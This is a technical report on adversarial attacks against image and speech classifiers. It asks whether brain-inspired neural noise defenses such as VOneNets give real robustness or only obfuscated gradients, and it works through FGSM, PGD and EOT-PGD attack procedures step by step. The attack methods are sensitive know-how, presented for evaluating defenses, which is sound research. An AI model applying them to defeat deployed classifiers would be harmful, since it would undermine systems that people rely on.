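# Neural noise as a defense against adversarial examples: real robustness or obfuscated gradients

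## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and the variability of neurons

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine classifier get it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Artificial neural networks that classify pictures or speech are vulnerable to such inputs, and researchers have proposed many defenses. Some defenses add random noise to a network's internal responses, and some of these model the noise on biology. Neurons in the visual cortex respond a little differently each time the same picture appears, and networks with similar variability resist adversarial attacks better than the same networks without it. Researchers disagree about how much of that resistance is real. Attackers usually build adversarial examples by following gradients, and noise corrupts gradients, so a noisy network may score well only because the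 attack used to test it was too weak.

### How attackers build adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for changes to an image that maximized a network's prediction error, and found hardly perceptible ones that made it misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of a panda photograph that a network labels correctly, although it mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) formally defines $x'$ as an adversarial example for $x$ when the distance between them is small and $c(x') \neq c^*(x)$,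 where $c(x)$ is the classifier's answer and $c^*(x)$ is the true label.

Attackers find such an $x'$ by adapting the procedure used to train the classifier. Training uses a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ the input and $y$ the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The attacker then changes the pixels to raise the loss.

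Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why tiny changes to an image are enough to fool a classifier. Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. If the attacker shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so shifts of 1/255 of the brightness range change the sum by roughly $590m$. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and would typically change it by about $1.5m$, if the weights are similar in size. This difference is why a classifier can tolerate a grainy photograph and still fail on an adversarial one.

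Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the idea to a whole network in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε at 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller stride. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in this form:

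$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside that set back to the nearest permitted value. The attack usually starts from a random point near the original image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand other such attacks too. The conjecture assumes that the gradients carry useful information, which may not be true when the network is noisy.

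### The perturbation budget and the two accuracies

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. In most work on noisy networks, it applies to each pixel separately (an $\ell_\infty$ constraint). Researchers state it in units of 1/255 because an ordinary 8-bit image records brightness in 255 equal steps, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to eight steps. Budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are usual for networks trained specifically to resist attack.

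Research on brain-inspired noise has often used much smaller budgets. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) tested their noisy networks at 1/1020 and 1/255. The smaller figure is a quarter of one brightness step and a thirty-second of 8/255. Rounding the attacked picture to 8 bits would normally erase such a small change, so the adversarial image exists only as the more precise numbers that the attacker feeds to the network. Dapello and colleagues set the attack strength at which networks without special training still differed from one another. At 1/255, the accuracy of their three undefended networks had already dropped nearly to chance. But a result at 1/1020 is no evidence about robustness at 8/255, so figures from papers that use different budgets are not directly comparable.

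Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a specified attack has altered the inputs within a specified budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the network, and it can overstate the true robustness but not understate it, because a better attack might find mistakes that the first one missed.

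Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and gradients, but may query the network or build adversarial examples on a substitute network. Szegedy and colleagues had found that such examples can transfer from one network to another. For a network with randomness, Athalye and colleagues let the white-box attacker know the distribution of the noise but not the particular draw that the network will use to classify the finished image.

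Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, is the standard defense and the usual benchmark for noisy networks. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and cut their digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on images with random changes of the same maximum size, and the error was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Random changes with a mean of zero rarely increase the loss, so the network learns little from them.

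Mądry and colleagues turned the method into an optimization problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part uses PGD to find the worst permitted change $\delta$ for each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, at ε = 8/255 gave the following results.

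| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself (white-box) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself (white-box) | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy (black-box) | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on ordinary pictures (black-box) | 86.0% |

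More steps do more damage, and attackers do better with access to the weights than without it, as one would expect from a network whose gradients are sound. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean pictures after ordinary training, so the defense lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation and tends to protect best against the type of change used in training, which is part of the appeal of an alternative that needs no adversarial examples.

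### Why neurons look noisy

The idea for that alternative comes from recordings of single neurons. A cortical neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and when an animal sees the same picture repeatedly, the number of spikes varies from trial to trial. Neuroscientists often compare this variability with a Poisson process, in which spikes occur independently at some average rate and the variance of the spike count equals its mean. Under this model, a neuron that fires 4 spikes on average would have a standard deviation of 2, and one that fires 100 would have a standard deviation of 10, so the noise grows with the response but shrinks relative to it.

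Softky and Koch (1993), in *The Highly Irregular Firing of Cortical Cells Is Inconsistent with Temporal Integration*, measured how close real neurons come to firing at random, using recordings from awake macaques in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision) and a motion-sensitive region called MT. They computed the ratio of the variance of the spike count to its mean, which is 1 for a Poisson process, and a measure of how irregular the gaps between spikes are, which is near 0 for evenly spaced spikes and 1 for fully random ones. Nearly all the neurons were close to random. This was a puzzle because a model neuron that summed many small independent inputs fired far more regularly.

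Some of the variability has identifiable causes. Goris, Movshon and Simoncelli (2014), in *Partitioning neuronal variability*, built a model that separates the randomness of spike generation from slower swings in a neuron's excitability, which can come from arousal, attention or adaptation. The split follows from a general rule about variances. If $N$ is the spike count and $\lambda$ the underlying firing rate on a given trial, then

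$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[N \mid \lambda]) + \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(N \mid \lambda)]$$

The first term of the sum is the variance from changes in the rate, and the second is the variance that remains when the rate is fixed. For Poisson spiking, the second term equals the mean count, so the total exceeds the mean whenever the rate fluctuates. Rupasinghe, Charles and Pillow (2025), in *Continuous partitioning of neuronal variability*, point out that the 2014 model describes counts in time bins of one chosen size and does not carry over to other sizes.

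Recent measurements have also weakened the assumption that spiking is Poisson. Aghamohammadi, Chandrasekaran and Engel (2025), in *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability*, estimated the irregularity of spike generation separately from changes in rate and found that exact Poisson irregularity was "a rare exception, not a rule". Irregularity was lower in higher sensory-motor areas than in visual areas. In macaque V1, *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits* found that the ratio of variance to mean dropped as a small stimulus grew to fill the region of space to which the neuron responds, whereas it would stay at 1 for a Poisson process. Network designers adopted the rule that variance equals the mean because it is simple and approximately true of cortical noise.

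Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) write in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* that whether the brain benefits from neural noise is still debated. They note that peripheral sensory neurons respond far more consistently than cortical ones. This contrast has led many researchers to wonder whether cortical variability has a function.

### Gradient obfuscation

Robust accuracy is weak evidence of robustness if the attack malfunctioned. Athalye and colleagues studied defenses that make the attacker's gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, and called this effect obfuscated gradients. This report uses "gradient obfuscation" to mean robustness that appears only for this reason. Athalye and colleagues distinguished three ways that gradients become obfuscated.

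Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a defense includes an operation with no usable derivative, such as some ways of cleaning up the image before classification, or because the arithmetic is numerically unstable. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a network repeatedly and feeds each output into the next run. This behaves like one extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows uncontrollably before it reaches the pixels. Stochastic gradients are the kind relevant to neural noise. If the network is random, or applies a random transformation to its input, each gradient reflects one random draw, and an attacker who uses a single draw gets a poor estimate of the direction that would raise the loss on average. The attacker can get a better estimate by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation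 (EOT).

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the 2018 ICLR conference, a leading machine-learning venue, whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The other two were both forms of adversarial training. Noise defenses have a particularly bad record. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report that obfuscation is often the main source of these defenses' robustness and that the common warning signs do not reliably reveal it. To prove a defense robust, its designers would have to show that no attack can succeed, since a single successful attack refutes it.

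### Three accounts of why a noisy network resists attack

Suppose a network with built-in noise keeps much of its accuracy under PGD while its noise-free counterpart collapses. One possible explanation is that the noise makes the attack ineffective. Each PGD step follows the gradient from a different random draw, so the steps partly cancel and the attacker ends up far from the worst image within the perturbation budget. If this fully explains the difference, robust accuracy should fall toward that of the noise-free network as the attacker averages gradients over more draws per step.

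Another explanation is that training with noise changed the network. Its later layers had to classify correctly from noisy responses, so they may have learned to depend less on small differences. In that case, some robustness should survive with the noise switched off. Dapello and colleagues reported in 2020 that a large share of the robustness remained when they removed the noise only during the attack, and they concluded that training with noise had changed the network. The digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues is a reason for caution, because training with random noise barely helped there. However, they added noise to the pixels, while the brain-inspired networks add it inside the network, after a fixed model of V1 called the VOneBlock.

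Noise at test time may also hide small perturbations. A perturbation shifts the network's internal responses, and if the noise already scatters them more widely than this shift, later layers receive nearly the same spread of values with or without the attack. This protection would hold even against an attacker with perfect gradients. It would disappear when the noise is off, and it should fade as the perturbation size ε grows. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) reports such an overlap between the responses to clean and perturbed inputs in vision and speech networks.

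All three accounts can be partly true of the same network. In the 2021 speech experiments, adding noise only during training improved robustness, and keeping it on during the attack and the test improved robustness further. The first gain is consistent with a change in the network itself. The second could come from the noise hiding the adversarial perturbation, from gradients too noisy for the attacker to use, or from both.

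## How noise is added to a brain-inspired network

A VOneNet is an image classifier whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex (V1), including its noise. Dapello, Marques and colleagues designed it in 2020 after comparing 30 trained networks with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1. Networks that better predicted the neurons' responses also tended to be more accurate under weak attacks (correlation 0.85). The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 best and lost little accuracy under attack, but the correlation was still 0.73 without them. This result suggested building a model of V1 into a network. The correlation cannot explain what the noise does, though, because VOneNets with and without noise predicted V1 responses about equally well but differed greatly in robustness.

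A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes a picture by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across it. Dapello and colleagues replaced the first block of layers in three ordinary CNNs, including the widely used ResNet50, with the VOneBlock. They then trained the remaining layers in the usual way on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

### Fixed filters and two types of cell

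The VOneBlock begins with Gabor filters, a long-established model of how V1 neurons respond to a picture. A Gabor filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out toward its edges. It responds strongly where the picture contains stripes or edges of a similar width and orientation. Up to a constant factor, its weight at position $(u, v)$ is

$$G(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{u'^2}{2\sigma_u^2} - \frac{v'^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f u' + \phi)$$

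where $u'$ and $v'$ are the coordinates after a rotation to the filter's orientation, $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ set the size and shape of the patch, $f$ is the number of stripes per unit of distance, and $\phi$ shifts the stripes sideways.

Most CNNs learn their first filters from the training images. Dapello and colleagues instead drew the orientation, stripe frequency, size and shape of each filter at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in macaque V1. Each filter covers only one of the image's three color channels. These filters are more varied than those a standard CNN learns, and they stay fixed during training.

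The next stage turns the filter outputs into the responses of two types of neuron. Simple cells respond to a stripe pattern only when its light and dark bars fall in the right places. The VOneBlock models them by keeping positive filter outputs and setting negative ones to zero. Complex cells respond to the same pattern wherever the bars fall. The VOneBlock models them with two filters that are identical except for a quarter-cycle shift of the stripes. It computes the response from the sum of their squared outputs, which stays nearly constant as the bars move.

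The standard model has 256 filters for simple cells and 256 for complex cells, and it computes each filter's response at 56 by 56 positions. This gives about 1.6 million units, more than ten times the number of values in the input image. After the noise generator, a trained layer combines the 512 responses at each position into the smaller number that the rest of the network takes as input.

Keeping the filters fixed also prevents training from enlarging their responses until the noise becomes negligible by comparison. In a VOneNet, the signal-to-noise ratio at the first stage stays where the designers set it, and only the later layers can adapt.

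### The noise generator

The noise generator treats each response as an expected number of spikes. Dapello and colleagues rescaled the responses so that their average matched recordings from a population of V1 neurons over 25 milliseconds. In that time, a neuron fired 0.324 spikes on average when a picture was present and 0.073 spontaneously, or about 13 and 3 spikes per second. The generator then adds noise with a variance equal to the expected count and undoes the rescaling, so the average response is unchanged.

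Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, write the whole operation as

$$\mathrm{sto}(z) = z + \frac{\mathcal{N}(0, |l(z)|)}{a}, \qquad l(z) = az + b$$

Here $z$ is the response of one unit, $l(z)$ is its expected spike count, and $\mathcal{N}(0, |l(z)|)$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $|l(z)|$. Su and Kempe report that the code released with the VOneNet uses $a = 0.35$ and $b = 0.07$. The constant $b$ corresponds to spontaneous firing, so even a unit with no response to the picture is noisy. The network makes a new, independent draw for each unit every time it processes a picture, both in training and in use.

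For a unit with $z = 1$, the expected count is $0.35 + 0.07 = 0.42$ spikes. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.42} \approx 0.65$ spikes. Dividing by 0.35 to return to the scale of $z$ gives about 1.85, so the noise is almost twice as large as the response. The same calculation for other responses gives the following figures.

| Response $z$ | Expected spikes in 25 ms | Standard deviation of the noise | Response divided by noise |
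|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.85 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 3.46 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 5.40 | 1.85 |

A single draw from one unit carries little information. About three in ten draws from a unit with $z = 1$ fall below zero, the average output of a unit that does not respond at all. The later layers can still classify the picture because they combine many units. Averaging 100 units with the same response and independent noise would make the noise ten times smaller, about 0.19 instead of 1.85. Real units respond differently from one another, so the reduction is not this simple in practice.

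The amount of noise depends on the choice of a 25-millisecond window. A longer window would contain more spikes, and under a Poisson model the noise relative to the response is inversely proportional to the square root of the window's length, so it would be half as large at 100 milliseconds. Recordings from V1 therefore determine the noise level only after the designer has chosen a window.

### Why Gaussian noise stands in for spike counts

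The VOneBlock adds Gaussian noise, which gives its responses the mean and variance of a Poisson distribution but not its shape. Real spike counts are whole numbers and cannot be negative, and at such low firing rates the difference between the two distributions is large. A Poisson neuron with a mean of 0.42 spikes would fire no spikes in 66% of trials and one spike in 28%. The Gaussian version gives a continuous range of values, and about a quarter of its draws correspond to negative spike counts.

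In exchange, gradients can pass through the noise. The generator draws a number $\eta$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and computes

$$\mathrm{sto}(z) = z + \frac{\eta\sqrt{az+b}}{a}$$

This is the reparameterization trick. All the randomness is in $\eta$, which does not depend on the picture. Once $\eta$ has a value, the output is a smooth function of $z$ with the derivative

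$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sto}(z)}{\partial z} = 1 + \frac{\eta}{2\sqrt{az+b}}$$

The second term appears because the noise grows with the response. It averages to zero but can be large in a single draw. At $z = 1$, the derivative is $1 + 0.77\eta$, which is negative in about one draw in ten. With noise of constant size, the derivative at this stage would always be 1.

An attacker needs this derivative because the pixels come before the noise, but training a VOneNet does not, because all the trainable weights come after the noise. Dapello and colleagues used the trick to keep the gradients intact when they attacked their own networks. The filters and the two cell types also have usable derivatives, so stochastic gradients should be the only concern in the VOneBlock among the three forms of gradient obfuscation that Athalye and colleagues described.

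A generator that drew actual spike counts would block the gradient. A tiny change in $z$ would usually leave the count the same and occasionally make it jump by one, so the derivative would be zero almost everywhere. The attacker would have to replace it with a surrogate gradient, the derivative of some smooth function that resembles the jump. A poorly chosen surrogate could make the network look more robust than it is, which would be another case of gradient obfuscation.

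### Other noise designs

The simplest alternative is to give every unit noise of the same size. In 2021, Dapello and colleagues built a VOneNet with constant-variance Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equaled the average response of all units to a reference set of natural images. This noise obscures weak responses but hardly affects strong ones. Poisson-like noise shrinks as the response shrinks, so it obscures weak responses less.

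Dapello and colleagues also built a smaller VOneNet for CIFAR-10 images, with 64 filters of half the usual size, and trained versions with different amounts of noise. The noise's standard deviation ranged from about a fortieth of the average response to more than twenty times it. For the Poisson-like version, they varied the ratio $r$ of variance to mean, which is 1 in the original design, so that the noise became $\mathcal{N}(0, rz)$. They acknowledge that changing the filters to fit such small images disrupts the match with V1, so the CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence about the biological model than the ImageNet results.

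Su and Kempe removed the conversion to spike counts by setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The variance still equals the response, but the noise in a unit with $z = 1$ has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 1.85, and a silent unit has no noise. Any comparison with the original design therefore reflects a difference in the amount of noise as well as its form.

Su and Kempe also replaced the Gabor filters with a scattering transform, a fixed mathematical operation that breaks an image down into wave-like patterns at several scales and was not fitted to neurons. They then added Gaussian noise of constant variance and tuned only its size. If such a network resists attack as well as a VOneNet does, the resistance does not depend on an accurate copy of V1.

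For speech, the 2021 work by Dapello and colleagues added noise after a model of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound by frequency. The model passes a two-second recording through 211 filters that cover 50 Hz to 10 kHz, measures how the strength of each frequency band changes over time, and compresses the result by raising it to the power 0.3. The system then adds Gaussian noise of constant variance, and a complete ResNet50 identifies the spoken word. Every step has a derivative, so an attacker can compute changes to the original sound wave.

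Dapello and colleagues had no neural recordings for setting the speech network's noise level, so they tried several levels and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy under attack. Its standard deviation was 0.125, slightly below the average value in the cochlear model's output. They therefore chose the level using the same kind of test that later measured the network's robustness, whereas the VOneNet's noise level came from recordings made for other purposes. This makes the speech results weaker evidence that a biologically realistic amount of noise helps.

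The noise level can also be a trained parameter. If the noise is $\sigma\eta$, the reparameterization trick gives a gradient for $\sigma$ just as it does for $z$, so training can adjust $\sigma$ like any other weight. Noise usually makes ordinary pictures harder to classify, and training on clean pictures alone would tend to shrink $\sigma$ toward zero. To prevent this, the designer has to add something that favors noise, such as a penalty on small values of $\sigma$ or adversarial examples in the training set.

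All these designs draw the noise independently for each unit. In the brain, many neurons probably share some of their variability, since a change in arousal or attention can affect whole groups at once. Shared noise does not average out in the same way. If every pair of $n$ units has noise with correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

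For 100 units, each with a noise standard deviation of 1.85, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation of their average from 0.19 to about 0.61, and adding more units cannot bring it below 0.59. Correlated noise could therefore harm clean accuracy much more than independent noise of the same strength, or hide larger perturbations. The effect depends on whether the shared noise changes responses in the directions that later layers use to tell classes apart.

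### Noisy spiking neurons

Spiking neural networks are closer to biology, because their units communicate with pulses over a series of time steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, add noise inside such units. Their starting point is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron, which accumulates input in a quantity called the membrane potential, loses part of it at each time step, and fires when the potential reaches a threshold. The noisy version, Noisy-LIF, is

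$$V[t] = \tau U[t-1] + W S_{\text{in}}[t] + \xi[t]$$

where $V[t]$ is the potential at step $t$, $U[t-1]$ is what remained after the previous step, $\tau$ is the fraction that does not leak away, $W S_{\text{in}}[t]$ is the weighted input from other neurons, and $\xi[t]$ is Gaussian noise. If $V[t]$ reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and its potential resets. Wang and colleagues used a threshold of 1, a $\tau$ of 0.5, a noise variance of 0.4 and four time steps for each picture.

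The noise makes firing probabilistic. Without it, an attack that pushes the potential from 0.9 to 1.1 always makes a silent neuron fire. With it, the same push raises the probability of firing only from 44% to 56%. Wang and colleagues intended this benefit, but by their own formula, more noise makes the firing probability less sensitive to small changes only when the potential is within one standard deviation (about 0.63 here) of the threshold. Farther away, more noise makes it more sensitive. Their full method therefore also adds a term to the training loss that pushes potentials away from the threshold, so its results do not measure the effect of the noise alone.

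Noise also causes errors when there is no attack. The neuron at 0.9 would fire 44% of the time, although it would never fire without noise. Because a spike is all or nothing, Wang and colleagues train the network with surrogate gradients, which approximate the derivative. An attacker who uses the same gradients has to deal with both the noise and the approximation, whereas an attacker of a VOneNet faces only the noise.

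### One noisy pass or an average of several

A VOneNet processes a picture once, with one set of noise draws, so the same picture can get different answers on different runs. In 2021, Dapello and colleagues contrasted this design with two earlier defenses that process each picture several times with new noise and combine the results. Random self-ensemble, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds noise to the pixels and to intermediate layers. Randomized smoothing, by Cohen and colleagues in 2019, adds Gaussian noise to the pixels only and can provide a mathematical guarantee against perturbations up to a certain size.

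Whether a network answers from one noisy pass or takes a majority vote over many changes what robust accuracy measures. Suppose a network has to choose between two classes, and an attacked picture still gets the right answer on 60% of noise draws. A single-pass network is right 60% of the time, while one that takes a majority vote over 101 passes is right about 98% of the time. If a stronger attack lowers the share of correct draws to 40%, the single-pass network is right 40% of the time and the voting network only about 2%. Accuracy should therefore fall more gradually for a single-pass network as attacks get stronger, but some of the accuracy that remains comes from draws that happen to give the right answer. An attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly can keep trying until a draw gives the wrong one.

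Averaging over 101 passes also takes about 101 times as long as running one, and it reduces the noise that the design was meant to include. For example, averaging the output of a VOneNet's noise generator over four draws would have the same effect as extending the simulated viewing time from 25 to 100 milliseconds.

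## How noise spoils an attacker's gradient and how averaging restores it

The gradient an attacker computes from a noisy network is exact for only one draw of the random numbers η. A change to the image that raises the loss under that draw may lower it under the draw the network uses to classify the altered image.

In a VOneNet, the noise draw affects the gradient by changing the derivative of the noise generator, which is $1 + 0.77\eta$ for a unit with a response of 1. The draw also changes the values that reach the later layers. Many units there pass on positive values and block negative ones, so the gradient passes through a different set of units on each draw.

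PGD is especially sensitive to such errors because it uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. A pixel whose gradient is tiny and mostly random moves as far as one whose gradient is large and reliable. If the noise flips the sign, the pixel moves a full step in the wrong direction.

### The loss the attacker should maximize

Let $f(x, \eta)$ be the network's output for picture $x$ under draw η. The attacker cannot know which draw the network will use, so the natural goal is to maximize the average loss over all possible draws:

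$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[L(f(x+\delta, \eta), y)\right]$$

The distribution of η does not depend on the picture, so the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients. The attacker can estimate it from $k$ draws:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[L(f(x,\eta),y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\nabla_x L(f(x,\eta),y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(x,\eta_j),y)$$

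The random error of this estimate is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{k}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Averaging works only if each gradient includes every term. In a VOneNet, the size of the noise depends on the image, and an attacker who treats the noise as a constant leaves out the term $0.77\eta$. That term averages to zero on its own, but not after it is multiplied by the gradient of the later layers, which depends on the same $\eta$, so averaging would converge on the wrong direction.

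Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed this averaging method, EOT, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* because adversarial images often stop working when someone prints them and photographs them from a new angle. They maximized an image's average success over random rotations, shifts, brightness changes and Gaussian noise, drawing new transformations at every gradient step. They used the method to color a 3D-printed turtle that an ImageNet classifier labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2.

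Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then applied EOT to defenses that use randomness, in a paper at the same 2018 machine-learning conference. An attacker can treat a network's internal noise like an unpredictable camera angle, because in both cases one image must work under many random conditions. The turtle experiments suggest that noise might still offer some real protection. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation, even when the attacker averaged over them. An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget might therefore fail on some images that would be vulnerable without noise.

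### The EOT-PGD algorithm

EOT-PGD replaces the single gradient in each PGD step with an average. In *Torchattacks* (2020), a paper on a library of attack programs, the developers credit this combination to Zimmermann, who proposed it in 2019 against networks with random weights. The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps $T$ and a number of gradient samples $k$, and then proceeds as follows:

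1. Start from a random picture $x^0$ within ε of the original $x$.
2. At step $t$, make $k$ new noise draws $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_k$.
3. For each draw, run the network on $x^t$ and compute $g_j = \nabla_x L(f(x^t, \eta_j), y)$.
4. Compute the average $\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j g_j$.
5. Set $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)\right)$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until $t = T$, and return $x^T$.

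With $k = 1$, this is ordinary PGD. The attack takes $T \times k$ gradient computations for each starting point, so 200 steps with 20 draws per step take 4,000.

The draws in step 2 have to be new each time. If the attacker reuses the same few draws, the perturbation may exploit peculiarities of those draws and fail on others. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found this problem in the original test of a defense that randomly resizes and pads pictures. An attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns left 32.8% accuracy, while EOT reduced it to 0.0%. New draws can take a lot of computation, so Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues reused some in their 3D experiments, averaging over 40 views at each step, of which at least 8 were new.

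### How many draws a step needs

Suppose that a pixel's gradient has an average of μ over all draws and a standard deviation of σ, and that μ is a tenth of σ. If the errors are roughly normal, the sign of the averaged gradient is correct with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\left(0.1\sqrt{k}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this probability for several values of $k$. It also gives the resulting increase in the loss as a share of what an attacker with perfect gradients would achieve, assuming that the loss is linear in the pixels and that every pixel has the same ratio of μ to σ. The third column is for one step that uses the whole budget. The last column is for many steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

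| Gradient samples ($k$) | Chance that the sign is correct | Share of the maximum effect, one full-size step | Share of the maximum effect, many steps of 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% | 26% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% | 65% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

Signs that are correct only 54% of the time still help an attacker because their small advantage adds up over many pixels. In the first section's example of a weighted sum over 150,000 pixel values, 54% correct signs would shift the sum by about $47m$, compared with $590m$ for perfect signs and $1.5m$ for random ones. A single noisy gradient is much better than a random guess, but it does far less damage than the budget allows.

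The number of draws needed depends on the square of the ratio of σ to μ. If μ were a hundredth of σ instead of a tenth, the attacker would need 10,000 draws to get 84% of the signs correct. So no single value of $k$ is enough for all networks.

### More steps or more draws

Successive PGD steps also average the noise, because each step uses a new draw and each pixel's total change is the sum of its moves. This is why the last column of the table is higher than the third. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, make the same point about iterative attacks and add that a few draws per step may be enough.

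Smaller steps average out the noise better. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel that starts from its original value can take only nine values, and a few unlucky draws erase most of its progress. In the example with $k = 1$, the attack never gets beyond about 26% of the maximum on average, however many steps it takes. Steps of 0.25/255 would raise this ceiling to about 82%, but the pixel would need several hundred steps to reach it. An evaluator who runs PGD for 1,000 steps without reducing the step size may see accuracy level off and wrongly conclude that the attack has converged.

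For a fixed number of gradient computations, whether to average more draws or take more steps depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss were exactly linear, an attacker with 400 gradient computations should average them all and take one full-size step, which would achieve about 95% of the maximum effect. Taking 400 small steps with one draw each would achieve no more than 82%. But a real network's gradient changes as the picture changes, so the averaged direction may become inaccurate partway through a large step. Evaluators therefore need many steps as well as many draws, and they can find a good balance only by trying several combinations.

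The number of draws per step varies widely among published attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that 10 draws per step gave useful gradients for a network that randomly switches off some of its units. Popovic and colleagues used 25 draws and 10 steps for one network and restarted the attack five times. *Learn2Perturb* (2020), a paper on a defense with trained noise levels, reports tests with 80 draws per step.

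### Averaging losses or averaging probabilities

The attacker has to decide what to average. Let $p(\eta)$ be the probability that the network gives the correct label under draw η. With the usual loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability, there are two natural objectives:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[-\log p(\eta)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[p(\eta)\right]$$

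The first averages the losses, as in the algorithm above. The second averages the probabilities and then computes one loss. Däubener and Fischer point out that the two methods give the same gradient if the loss is linear in the network's outputs, but not in general.

A two-class network might give the correct label a probability of 0.01 on one noise draw and 0.9 on another. The first draw already produces the wrong answer, so making it more wrong gains the attacker nothing. If the attacker averages the losses, the first draw still has about ten times as much influence on the attack as the second. If the attacker averages the probabilities instead, the second draw has about nine times as much influence as the first, so the attack concentrates on the draw that is still correct.

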